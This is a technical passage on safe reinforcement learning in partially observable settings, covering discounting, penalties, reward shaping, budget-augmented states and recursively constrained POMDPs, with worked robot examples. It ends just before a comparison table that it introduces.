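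The discount factor does describe the task if each step carries a real chance that the run stops for outside reasons, with no further reward. A γ of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance of stopping at each step. At that rate, the robot completes the twenty-step route only 36% of the time, so hurrying makes sense. This reasoning doesn't justify a γ of 0.95 that a designer picked because a solver ran well with it.

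Subtracting c from the reward at each step, instead of discounting, leads to the same difficulty. The safe route then has the higher expected return if 1 − 20c > 0.9 − 0.1P − 5c, or P > 150c − 1. The penalty P must exceed 2 when c is 0.02, and 6.5 when c is 0.05.

### Accidents long after the reward

In the two-route example, a penalty of 9 is enough at every discount factor below 1, because the crash would happen on the same step as the arrival at the goal and discounting shrinks both equally. When the accident comes much later than the reward, discounting shrinks the penalty more, so a fixed penalty is no longer enough at every discount factor.

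In a variant of this example, the robot always collects its reward after five steps on the short route, but it damages a seal on the way and is certain to break down 100 steps after the start. At γ = 0.95, the short route returns 0.774 − 0.0059P and the safe route returns 0.358, so the penalty P has to exceed about 70 for the safe route to have the higher return. If the breakdown comes after 200 steps, the penalty has to exceed about 11,800. At γ = 0.99, it only has to exceed 0.36 for a breakdown after 100 steps and 0.99 for one after 200.

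The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, as in the formula from *Safe Value Functions*. That formula assumes a maximum delay, but slow damage, such as wear or a leak, may not have one.

### The probability of reaching the goal

A discounted goal reward doesn't control how likely the robot is to succeed. At γ = 0.95, a five-step route that works only 47% of the time, and otherwise leaves the robot stuck but unharmed, has a higher return than the twenty-step route that always works. Raising R doesn't change which route is preferred, because it multiplies both returns by the same number. Changing P has no effect either, because neither route leads to an unsafe state.

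Without discounting, a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else makes the expected total reward equal to the probability of reaching the goal, as Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) point out in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*.

One of their examples shows how discounting changes this in a partially observable problem. An agent starts in a state where acting earns nothing. Each step of waiting has a 50% chance of moving it to a second state, where acting earns 1. The two states look identical, so the agent has to decide in advance how long to wait. After n steps of waiting, it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Without discounting, each extra step of waiting improves the expected reward, and the probability of success can get as close to 1 as desired.

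With discounting, the return is γⁿ · (1 − (1/2)ⁿ), and waiting too long reduces it:

| Discount factor γ | Best number of steps to wait | Probability of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.938 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.984 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.998 |

If the designer requires a success probability of at least 0.95, waiting five steps would be enough, because it gives a probability of 0.969. But at γ = 0.95, no value of R makes the agent wait for a fifth step. The designer would have to adjust γ, which would also change how the planner values everything else in the task.

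### What a discounted reward can express exactly

A designer could try to avoid these problems with a more sophisticated reward than −P and R. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers designers who know the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and who want to maximise either the probability of reaching a goal or the probability of staying safe forever. A translation of the objective into rewards is correct if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the objective, whatever the transition probabilities are.

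They prove that no discounted reward achieves this for reaching a goal, even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run. The proof starts with a model in which one action leads straight to the goal and the other leads to a place the agent never leaves. A correct reward must give the first action a higher return than the second by some margin.

With slightly different probabilities, the first action occasionally fails for good, while an agent that takes the second action has a tiny chance at each step of reaching the goal. The second action now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is better. But it usually takes so long that the discounted reward hardly changes, and the first action still earns more.

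Alur and colleagues state that the same proof works for safety with small changes. In an invented example, machine A has a 1% chance of failing on its first step and never fails after that. Machine B has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing at every step, so it is certain to fail eventually. If a failure brings a reward of −1 and γ is 0.95, the return is −0.0095 for A and −0.0019 for B, so the planner chooses B.

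The planner chooses A for any γ above about 0.9901. But if B's chance of failure drops below about one in a million per step, the planner chooses B even at γ = 0.9999. For every discount factor below 1, there is some failure rate at which the planner makes the wrong choice.

For each model, a suitable discount factor may still exist. Alur and colleagues describe earlier constructions for a broad class of requirements, including safety, in which every parameter value above some threshold gives the right policy. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know them can't be sure that the chosen value is high enough. Users of one of these constructions usually pick a large default value.

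An exact translation exists if the designer averages rewards over time instead of discounting them. The robot receives 1 at every step until its first violation and 0 from then on. Over an endless run, the average is 1 if the robot stays safe and 0 if it ever commits a violation, no matter how late. The expected average therefore equals the probability of staying safe, and the designer can write down the reward without knowing the transition probabilities.

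This exactness makes the answer sensitive to tiny errors in the model. If machine B never fails, its probability of staying safe forever is 1, but a failure probability of 10⁻¹² per step reduces that to 0. Its discounted return barely changes. Alur and colleagues use such jumps to prove that no translation to discounted rewards can guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for safety. This holds even if the designer may add states and actions to the model, as long as each step of the new model uses at most one step of the original.

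The same jumps affect learning by trial and error. If a machine fails once in a million steps, a learner that watches it for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, in which case it can't distinguish the machine from one that never fails. Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm for safety objectives can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a fixed number of mistakes if that number is set without regard to the transition probabilities.

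These impossibility results cover models with a visible state, and they also apply to POMDPs because a POMDP's observations can reveal the state. The results assume that runs have no time limit. If a mission lasts at most 500 steps, the designer can set γ to 1 and give a reward of −1 for the first violation only, which makes the expected total reward exactly minus the risk.

### A reward for safety and nothing else

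Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, show how closely a discounted reward can approximate safety in a POMDP. They look for a policy that stays safe forever with a probability above some threshold. Their sampling-based planner needs a discounted reward, so they convert the problem in three steps:

1. Treat every unsafe state as permanent, since a run that has entered one has already failed.
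2. Add a new state with its own observation. Every unsafe state now leads to this new state, which the system never leaves.
3. Give a reward of −1 for any action in an unsafe state and 0 for everything else.

The new state ensures that a failed run receives the −1 only once. The total reward is 0 for a safe run and −1 for a failed run, so the expected undiscounted total is minus the risk. Adding 1 gives the probability of staying safe.

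With discounting, a failure at step t counts for −γᵗ instead of −1. If T is the step at which the first failure happens, then

1 + E[discounted reward] = Pr(safe) + Σₜ Pr(T = t) · (1 − γᵗ)

The sum on the right is never negative, so this score can overstate safety but never understate it. For a given policy, the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but it can be very large even when γ is close to 1. Machine B's true safety probability is 0, but its score is 0.998 at γ = 0.95 and still 0.909 at γ = 0.999.

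How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policy, and Chakraborty and colleagues fix the policy before choosing γ in their proof. In general, no single γ works for all policies. A robot that stands still for 100 steps and then drives into an unsafe state has a risk of 1, but at γ = 0.95 its score is 0.994. With a higher γ, a longer wait would produce the same score.

The approximation works because safety is the only objective. No other reward competes with the −1, so a reward of −1,000 would lead to the same policy. A limit on risk adds no difficulty, because if the safest policy exceeds the limit, every other policy does too. Chakraborty and colleagues note that randomising cannot increase the probability of staying safe, so the planner doesn't need randomised policies.

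All of this changes when the task has a separate reward, because the planner must then weigh that reward against the risk. As in the damaged building, there may be no values of P and R that make it choose the right plan.

A designer can sometimes combine the two aims into a single event, such as reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. If the system can never leave an unsafe state, then with a one-time reward of 1 for reaching the goal, no penalty and no discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of that event. But this treats a crash as no worse than a harmless failure to reach the goal. A plan that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise would score higher than one that succeeds 85% of the time and never crashes.

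Chakraborty and colleagues use the discounted score to suggest actions and check safety separately. From the suggested actions, a learning algorithm builds a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a fixed amount of memory. A program called a model checker then computes the controller's probability of staying safe and compares it with the threshold. If the controller fails, the model checker returns a set of unsafe runs that help the algorithm correct it. A poor choice of γ may therefore stop the method from finding a controller, but it can't make an unsafe controller pass the check.

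They set γ to 0.95 in their experiments and acknowledge that they did not measure the resulting error for each problem. One test used random grids in which a robot had to avoid holes without being able to tell safe cells apart. With a threshold of 0.2, the method found a controller for all five grids of every size. With a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded on all five grids of 5 × 5 cells, two of 10 × 10, one of 15 × 15 and none of 20 × 20. A tool that searches directly through small controllers succeeded on four of the five largest grids, so suitable policies existed for those four. The discount factor may have contributed to the failures, but the planner also makes other approximations, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

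### Rewards that cancel out

A robot that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a long time to learn, so designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can lead the agent to avoid finishing the task. In an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bicycle-riding agent receives −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Riding back and forth then gains 1 each round trip, so the agent can earn more by never arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle in which the agent rode in circles around its starting point for this reason.

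The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each transition the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example with γ = 1, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Riding forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

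Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over the first n steps of any run, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as the run continues. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

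This also holds for suboptimal policies, so a policy whose return is 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping. In the two-route example, the penalty needed at γ = 0.95 remains 4.4 whatever potential the designer adds. Rewards that are not differences in potential can change the threshold, as the satellite example in *Safe Value Functions* showed.

A good potential can make learning much faster. Klassen points out that if Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the best return after shaping is zero from every state, which makes learning easy. Designers usually can't calculate that return, but they can estimate it. In a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, one estimate is −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal.

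Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the problem, a designer can't be sure that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, will preserve the optimal policy. Such a change can still preserve it in a particular problem, as a penalty of 2 does in the two-route example, where the short route stays optimal at γ = 0.95. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

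### A low potential on an unsafe state

Potential-based shaping can't impose a safety constraint because it doesn't change which policy is optimal. If the optimal policy is unsafe without shaping, a penalty that makes the robot safe has to change that policy, so the penalty can't be potential-based shaping.

This may seem surprising, because a designer can give the unsafe state a very low potential. Suppose that a crashed robot stays in the crash state forever, which has a potential of −100, while all other states have a potential of 0. At γ = 0.95, the shaping rewards are:

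- on entering the crash state: 0.95 × (−100) − 0 = −95
- on every later step: 0.95 × (−100) − (−100) = +5

A reward of 5 at every step forever, starting one step after the crash, has a discounted value of 0.95 × 5/(1 − 0.95) = 95 at the moment of the crash, which exactly cancels the penalty. In the two-route example, the short route therefore still returns 0.70 and the safe route 0.36. A potential of −1,000,000 would give the same result.

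The reward that offsets the loss of 95 from the crash builds up over many steps, and the robot has received about 90% of it after 45 steps. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead would count the loss but little of this later reward, so it might avoid the crash. But it would do so only because of its short horizon, and a better planner would choose the short route again.

If the run instead stops as soon as the robot crashes, the shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the run ends. With a potential of −100 for the crash state and 0 for the goal, a crash at step n reduces the return by 100γⁿ. This is the ordinary penalty encoding with P = 100, and it makes the robot take the safe route.

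Such a scheme works as a penalty because it breaks a condition of the theorem. To preserve the optimal policies, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever a run can end, so that the last transition offsets whatever remains of the initial loss. Without discounting, the potential must also be zero in an absorbing state, because the shaping reward for each step spent there is zero and the robot would never recover the initial loss. Time limits can accidentally cause the same problem. If training stops every run after 50 steps, a robot that crashes on step 40 misses most of the later rewards that would have offset its loss.

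### Potentials when the state is hidden

The cancellation also works in POMDPs. The proof requires only that the potential Φ have a value at each time step, and that value can depend on the hidden state, the latest observation, the whole history or the belief. If Φ depends on the hidden state, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, −Σₛ b₀(s)Φ(s), where b₀ is the initial belief. A planner with a model can compute such a potential in simulation, but a robot learning from its sensors would have to use one based on observations or beliefs.

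A potential based on the belief can't replace the penalty K on forbidden beliefs from the cup example, even though it can have any shape, including one that drops sharply when the believed probability of a collision exceeds 0.2. Suppose that γ is 1 and the potential is −30 for forbidden beliefs and 0 for all others. After using its left hand and seeing "no cup", the robot loses 30. If the run then continues for one step to an end state with potential zero, the robot gets the 30 back, and the left hand remains the better choice. If the run ends at the forbidden belief, the robot keeps the loss and the right hand becomes the better choice, because the potential has become an ordinary penalty.

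Shaping can still affect how a robot behaves while it learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A low potential near a hazard therefore acts like a pessimistic initial estimate, which may prevent some early accidents. In the two-route example with γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 2, the robot might begin by taking the safe route, but if it kept trying both routes for long enough, it would correct its estimates and settle on the short one.

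## Penalties that work once the state records the safety budget

Many safety limits apply to a running total, such as the charge a robot has used or the damage it has taken. A penalty on the current state can't enforce such a limit, because two runs can reach the same state with different amounts of the budget left.

Suppose the electronics of an inspection robot can absorb at most 3 units of radiation per mission. The robot drives down a corridor, where it absorbs 1 or 2 units with equal probability. At the junction, it can inspect either the pump room, which gives a reward of 10 and adds 2 units of exposure, or the control room, which gives a reward of 6 and adds 1 unit. A dosimeter shows its exposure so far.

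| Exposure in the corridor | Budget left at the junction | Total after the pump room | Total after the control room | Best permitted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | pump room |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | control room |

Choosing the room according to the remaining budget earns 8 on average and never exceeds the limit. But if the state records only the robot's location, no fixed penalty per unit of radiation produces this policy. With a penalty of p per unit, the pump room returns 10 − 2p from the junction and the control room returns 6 − p, whatever happened in the corridor. Below p = 4, the robot always inspects the pump room and exceeds the limit in half of all runs. Above p = 4, it always inspects the control room and earns 6. At p = 4, the returns are equal, so maximizing return does not require the choice of room to depend on the exposure in the corridor.

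An explicit limit of 3 units on expected exposure doesn't distinguish the two histories either. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction absorbs 3 units on average and also earns 8, but it exceeds 3 units in a quarter of its runs.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this problem by changing the state and the reward together. Their model has a visible state and a safety cost l(s, a) that is never negative. The construction has three steps:

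1. Add a number z to the state, starting at the full budget d.
2. After each step, subtract the safety cost and divide by the safety discount factor: zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γₗ.
3. Leave the task's own rewards unchanged while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, replace them with a penalty of n at every step.

The division in the second step accounts for discounting. If later costs count for less, the remaining budget covers more of them. Sootla and colleagues set γₗ to 1 in all their experiments, so z was the amount left.

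For the inspection robot, the junction becomes two states, one with 2 units left and one with 1. With 2 units left, choosing the pump room brings z to 0 without a penalty. With 1 unit left, it brings z to −1, and the robot loses n on the next step. Any n above 4 therefore gives the right choice in both states, with no upper limit, as with the penalty K on forbidden beliefs.

Because costs are never negative, the remaining budget z stays negative once it falls below zero. The final total is therefore within the limit exactly when z is at or above zero at every step, and a reward defined on the enlarged state can penalize any step where it isn't.

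Sootla and colleagues prove two results. The first holds when the task's costs are bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition, the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for example), and the transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action. For every finite n, some optimal policy then depends only on the state and the remaining budget, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. The second result is that if this limiting problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so.

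The almost-sure guarantee thus holds only for an infinite penalty, but a computer has to use a finite one. Suppose the robot has 1 unit left, and the pump room uses 2 units one time in a thousand and 1 unit otherwise. The robot then avoids the room only if 0.001n is more than 4, so n must be above 4,000.

In tests on simulated pendulums, the trained policies stayed within the budget in every trajectory, while methods that enforce the limit on average exceeded it in some. A hundred trajectories without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. In a harder navigation task, a few trajectories exceeded the budget. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some recurred at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1.

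When the penalty was tested on the double pendulum without adding z to the state, the policy used much less of its budget and did the task significantly worse, because it had to be cautious in case it had already used a lot. On a simpler pendulum, leaving out z made little difference because every run started from nearly the same position, so the amount used by any given time was similar in every run.

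The method does not prevent violations during training, while the agent is still learning what exhausts the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a follow-up called Simmer, which varies the budget during training and made exploration safer in experiments.

### One penalty for several kinds of limit

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) record the cost accumulated so far, which carries the same information as the remaining budget. The agent receives no penalty while this total is within the limit c_max. On the step that takes it over the limit, the penalty is λ times the total cost so far, and on each later step it is λ times the new cost. They also divide each penalty by γᵗ to cancel the discounting, so a late violation is penalized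 as much as an early one.

They relate this scheme and two variants of it to several constraints. In the table, Ψ* is the best return without a limit, and Ψ̄ is the best return if no run may exceed the limit. The margin φ* is c_max minus the largest expected cost that runs within the limit can contribute under any policy.

| Requirement | Penalty for a run over the limit | Size of λ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
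| No run exceeds c_max | λ × total cost | infinite | the best permitted policy |
| Expected cost at most c_max | λ × total cost | at least (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/φ* | a policy that complies |
| Risk of exceeding c_max at most α | λ × total cost | at least (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(α · c_max) | a policy that complies |
| Risk of exceeding c_max at most α | a fixed amount proportional to λ | any positive value | the best policy for some α that depends on λ |
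| Limit on the expected excess over c_max | λ × excess | any positive value | the best policy for some limit that depends on λ |

A policy that complies may still be overcautious. For the inspection robot, Ψ* is 10, Ψ̄ is 8 and c_max is 3. If the designer allows a risk of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum λ of 2/0.3, or about 6.7. But any λ above 1 is enough, because a run with 4 units of exposure loses 4λ and gains only 4 in reward. The robot then earns 8 and takes none of the allowed risk.

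But a risk of 0.1 would allow the robot to inspect the pump room in a fifth of the runs in which it has 1 unit left, which would raise its average reward to 8.4. No λ selects this policy. When λ is below 1, the robot always inspects the pump room, at a risk of 0.5, and when λ is above 1, it never does so with 1 unit left. The last two rows of the table don't solve this, because the designer chooses λ and has to accept the risk limit that goes with it. Recording the budget lets the robot tell its histories apart, but when some risk is allowed, the best policy may still require random choices.

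Like the simple bound for zero risk, the formulas require the value of a constrained problem, here Ψ̄. The margin φ* can also be zero, as it is for the inspection robot, whose best permitted policy uses exactly 3 units in every run. The formula for expected cost then gives no finite λ.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with some λ and reduce it by 5%, down to a fixed minimum, whenever the highest total cost in a batch of recent runs is below the limit. They acknowledge the starting value and the minimum might need tuning for each environment. In a grid with pits, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 was little better than no penalty. The algorithm in this test also restricted the agent to actions whose estimated total cost stayed within the limit, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty would work alone.

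### A multiplier that remembers the shortfall

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add the Lagrange multipliers to the state. In their example, an agent moves between three locations, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of locations 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible at location 0. From location 0 it has to move to 1 or 2, and from either of these it can stay or return to 0.

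Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at location 0, λ₁ for each step at location 1 and λ₂ for each step at location 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at location 0, the most the rules allow. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that weight's location forever. If both equal 1, every policy has the same return. So no pair of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirement.

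An agent that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability spends a third of its time at each location. An agent with memory can achieve the same shares without randomizing by repeating the cycle 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2. It stays at location 1 on its first step there and leaves on its second, so it takes different actions in the same place, as the inspection robot does at the junction.

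Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply the memory through the weights. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every combination of weights, with the weights as an extra input. During execution, it updates each weight after a fixed number of steps, with a feedback rule like that of Lee and colleagues:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + η · (1/3 − share of recent time at location i))

Here η is the step size. As long as a weight stays above zero, it is proportional to the total shortfall so far. When the shortfall grows large enough, the agent switches to a policy that stays at the neglected location. In a simulation of the example, none of the individual policies met the requirement, but the agent spent an average of a third of its time at location 1.

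Over time, this switching produces the mixture that a fixed weight can't select. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a single step's reward and its required average. In the example B is 2/3, so the average reward is at most about 0.11 below the optimal share of a third with a step size of 0.5, and at most about 0.011 below it with a step size of 0.05. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the recent averages are unbiased estimates of each policy's long-run performance.

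The agent has to keep updating the weights while it operates, because the latest policy alone may break the requirement, as in the multiplier search for the damaged building. Averaging all the policies would also work, but if the policies have many learned parameters, this could mean storing every version.

The guarantee covers averages over an endless run, so it is better suited to monitoring than to preventing irreversible damage. If the inspection robot used such a multiplier to keep its average exposure at 3 units, it could still absorb 4 on a particular mission. Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget is a more intuitive indicator of danger than a multiplier and makes the multiplier unnecessary. Their argument holds when the limit applies to each run, but when it applies only to the average, a strict budget would rule out policies that the limit permits.

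### Tracking the budget in a POMDP

Hidden states cause little trouble as long as the agent can observe how much of its safety budget it has used. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that if the cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, the agent needs only its usual belief about that state and the total cost so far. The inspection robot, for example, could read its accumulated dose from its dosimeter even if it were unsure of its position.

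Batteries are the standard case. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs*, include the charge level in the state and send the robot to a permanent dead end when the battery is empty. They assume that the robot can read the level exactly. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, relax this assumption slightly. If a gauge is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points, a robot that reads 40% can keep its guarantee by planning as if it had 35%, which makes it somewhat more cautious.

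Ajdarów and colleagues use no penalty. For each set of states the robot might be in, they calculate the lowest charge at which each action is still safe and block the action below that level. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) likewise enforces a known budget by blocking actions that would exceed it, which works because doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the budget. The paper distinguishes this from preventing collisions or low blood sugar, which depend on future chance events as well as on how much of the budget the agent uses.

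Recent work on software agents also makes costs visible to the agent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) models a task as a POMDP and counts the steps, tokens (units of text) or calls to outside services that the agent uses. After each turn, the system subtracts the cost from the budget and writes the remainder into the text the agent reads. The reward depends on the fraction of the budget spent.

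If the dosimeter breaks, the inspection robot can no longer observe its remaining budget. Suppose it has only a leak detector, which is 80% accurate at telling whether the corridor exposed the robot to 1 unit or 2. After a "low" reading, there is still a 20% chance that only 1 unit is left. The pump room then has an expected return of 10 − 0.2n, compared with 6 for the control room, so the robot avoids the pump room only if n is above 20.

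A penalty of 10 was more than enough with a dosimeter, but now the robot exceeds the limit in 10% of all runs. With any penalty above 20, even an infinite one, the robot never exceeds the limit, but it inspects the control room whatever the reading and earns 6 instead of 8.

Tracking the average budget would be a mistake. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) notes that POMDP planners conventionally define the cost at a belief as the average over the possible states. After a "low" reading, the average exposure is 1.2 units, which seems to leave 1.8. A room that adds 1.5 units would then seem safe, although it would take the robot over the limit one time in five. The paper instead plans with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. In the worst fifth of cases, the robot's average exposure in the corridor is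 2 units, so a planner using CVaR would count only 1 unit as remaining and rule the room out.

The planner also has to track the joint distribution of the hidden state and the amount of budget spent, as the 2015 paper does in the general case. Separate distributions can give the wrong risk. Suppose a leak, present in half of all runs, raises the exposure from 1 unit to 2 in both the corridor and the pump room. A robot that gets no readings and passes through both then exceeds 3 units with probability 0.5, because the two high exposures always occur together. A planner that treated them as independent would calculate 0.25.

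*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* allows costs that depend on the hidden state, but it guarantees only a limit on expected discounted cost. The learner remembers a window of its l most recent actions and the observations around them. The method relies on filter stability, the assumption that each new action and observation shrinks the difference between two earlier beliefs by at least a factor of 1 − κ. A policy's true expected cost then differs from its cost in the simplified model by at most

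2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, this error can be 0.78 for a window of ten steps but less than 0.001 for twenty. If the designer lowers the cost limit by this amount, every policy that complies in the simplified model also complies in the original one.

A hidden running total doesn't satisfy filter stability. If the robot absorbed an extra unit of radiation early in the mission and nothing later reveals it, that unit still counts at the end, no matter how long the window of recent observations is. Adding a hidden budget to the state would therefore break the assumption behind the guarantee. If the robot has no bound on what it has already spent, it can at best limit the probability of overspending the budget, which is again a requirement on its belief.

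## Where explicit constraints fail too

An explicit limit on expected cost can also make a robot reckless, even with an accurate model and no hidden budget. In the tunnel example, the highest-reward policy within the budget of 5 sends the rover into tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading. At that point, the expected cost ahead is 8 and the rover could still turn to tunnel B.

### One budget for both readings

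Ho and colleagues analyse a simplified version with fixed rewards. The rover can commit to tunnel B at the start, which earns 10 and has a cost of 5 in this version. Otherwise it approaches tunnel A and reads its sensor. Going through tunnel A then earns 12 whatever the reading, and switching to B earns less.

Always entering A uses exactly the budget, because the expected costs of 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "clear" average 5. The rover then earns 12, more than under any other policy within the budget. But in the half of runs where it observes "rocky", its expected cost is 8, even though switching to B would have kept that cost within 5. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*.

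Whether this is a fault depends on what the budget is for. If a company runs 100 rovers and pays for the wheels, always entering A and committing to B each have an expected total cost of 500, but entering A earns 1,200 instead of 1,000. If there is only one rover and nobody can repair it, the low cost after "clear" is no help once the sensor shows "rocky".

The averaging also violates Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most planning algorithms rely. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal policy is itself optimal from every situation the agent can reach, so a planner can solve the last decisions first and work backwards. This fails here because the right action after "rocky" depends on the cost of the other branch. If entering after "clear" had an expected cost of 3 instead of 2, the average would be 5.5 and the rover could no longer enter A after both readings, even though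 the situation after "rocky" would be the same.

A fixed penalty doesn't have this problem. In the first section's version of the example, a rover with a penalty of P for rocks enters tunnel A whenever the probability it assigns to rocks is below 1/P, regardless of what it would have done after the other reading.

Replanning after each observation can make the outcome worse. At the "rocky" belief, the rover has not yet incurred any cost, so a planner that starts afresh with a budget of 5 switches to tunnel B. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the replanning rover earned 6.12 on average, compared with 12 for the original plan and 10 for committing to B at the start. The 6.12 average is consistent with earning 12 after "clear" and nothing after "rocky". The planner approaches tunnel A for a reward that it later gives up in half of all runs.

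Banning randomised policies would not prevent this behaviour, because the policy that always enters A is deterministic. A method that uses randomised policies can, however, build the behaviour in from the start. In *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) set a minimum probability of satisfying rules such as returning to a charger when the battery is low. Their method produces a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one before the run. The guarantee covers the mixture, so the policy the agent draws may fall short of the minimum.

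Chance constraints average over branches too. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) limits the probability that the total reward falls below a threshold. Its planner gives each possible observation its own risk limit, and only the average of these limits, weighted by probability, must stay within the original limit. With an original limit of 0.5 and two equally likely readings, the planner could allow a risk of 1 after one reading, where it would maximize reward without any constraint, and a risk of 0 after the other.

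### A limit at every belief

To fix this, Ho and colleagues propose the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), which applies the limit again after every history of actions and observations. The expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed the original budget. Equivalently, the planner tracks a remaining budget d, and the expected cost ahead must be at most d from every belief the rover can reach. The planner updates d as Sootla and colleagues do, except that it subtracts each action's expected cost instead of its actual cost. Always entering tunnel A is no longer allowed, because after "rocky" the expected cost ahead is 8 and d is still 5. The best remaining policy is to commit to tunnel B, for a reward of 10.

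If any policy complies with the limit, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions at random. Each action leads to its own later histories, and the limit applies to all of them, so each action must comply on its own. The planner can then always take the one with the higher reward. In the damaged building, the limit rules out choosing at random between waiting outside and searching every floor, because searching every floor breaks the limit. The best permitted plan is the ground-floor search, which no fixed penalty can select.

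That plan earns 4, compared with 5 for the lottery. The loss from giving up randomised policies can be much larger. In a maze where a robot performs risky tasks, Chatterjee and colleagues' planner earned 1,167 on average with a risk limit of 0.41, but only 645 when restricted to deterministic policies. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, it earned 696 with randomised policies and 107 without them.

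The recursive limit also restores Bellman's principle if the state includes both the belief and the remaining budget. Ho and colleagues prove that repeated backward updates converge to the optimal reward. But the initial values must already separate situations where some policy can comply from those where none can, and telling them apart may require looking infinitely far ahead.

Their algorithm, ARCS, handles this by starting with a policy that minimizes expected cost. If this policy never costs more than 0.1 per step, the remaining budget is 1 and γ is 0.95, the discounted cost stays within the budget for at least 13 steps. If the cost per step never exceeds 0.05, it stays within the budget forever, since 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. ARCS then searches for policies with more reward while tracking how long each is guaranteed to stay within the budget. It never finishes on some problems, but when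 it does, its policy satisfies the constraint at every belief and is within a chosen distance of the optimum.

The table compares ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm that applies the budget only at the start. A run counts as a violation if the remaining budget d falls below zero. RockSample is a standard problem in which a rover collects rocks of uncertain value.

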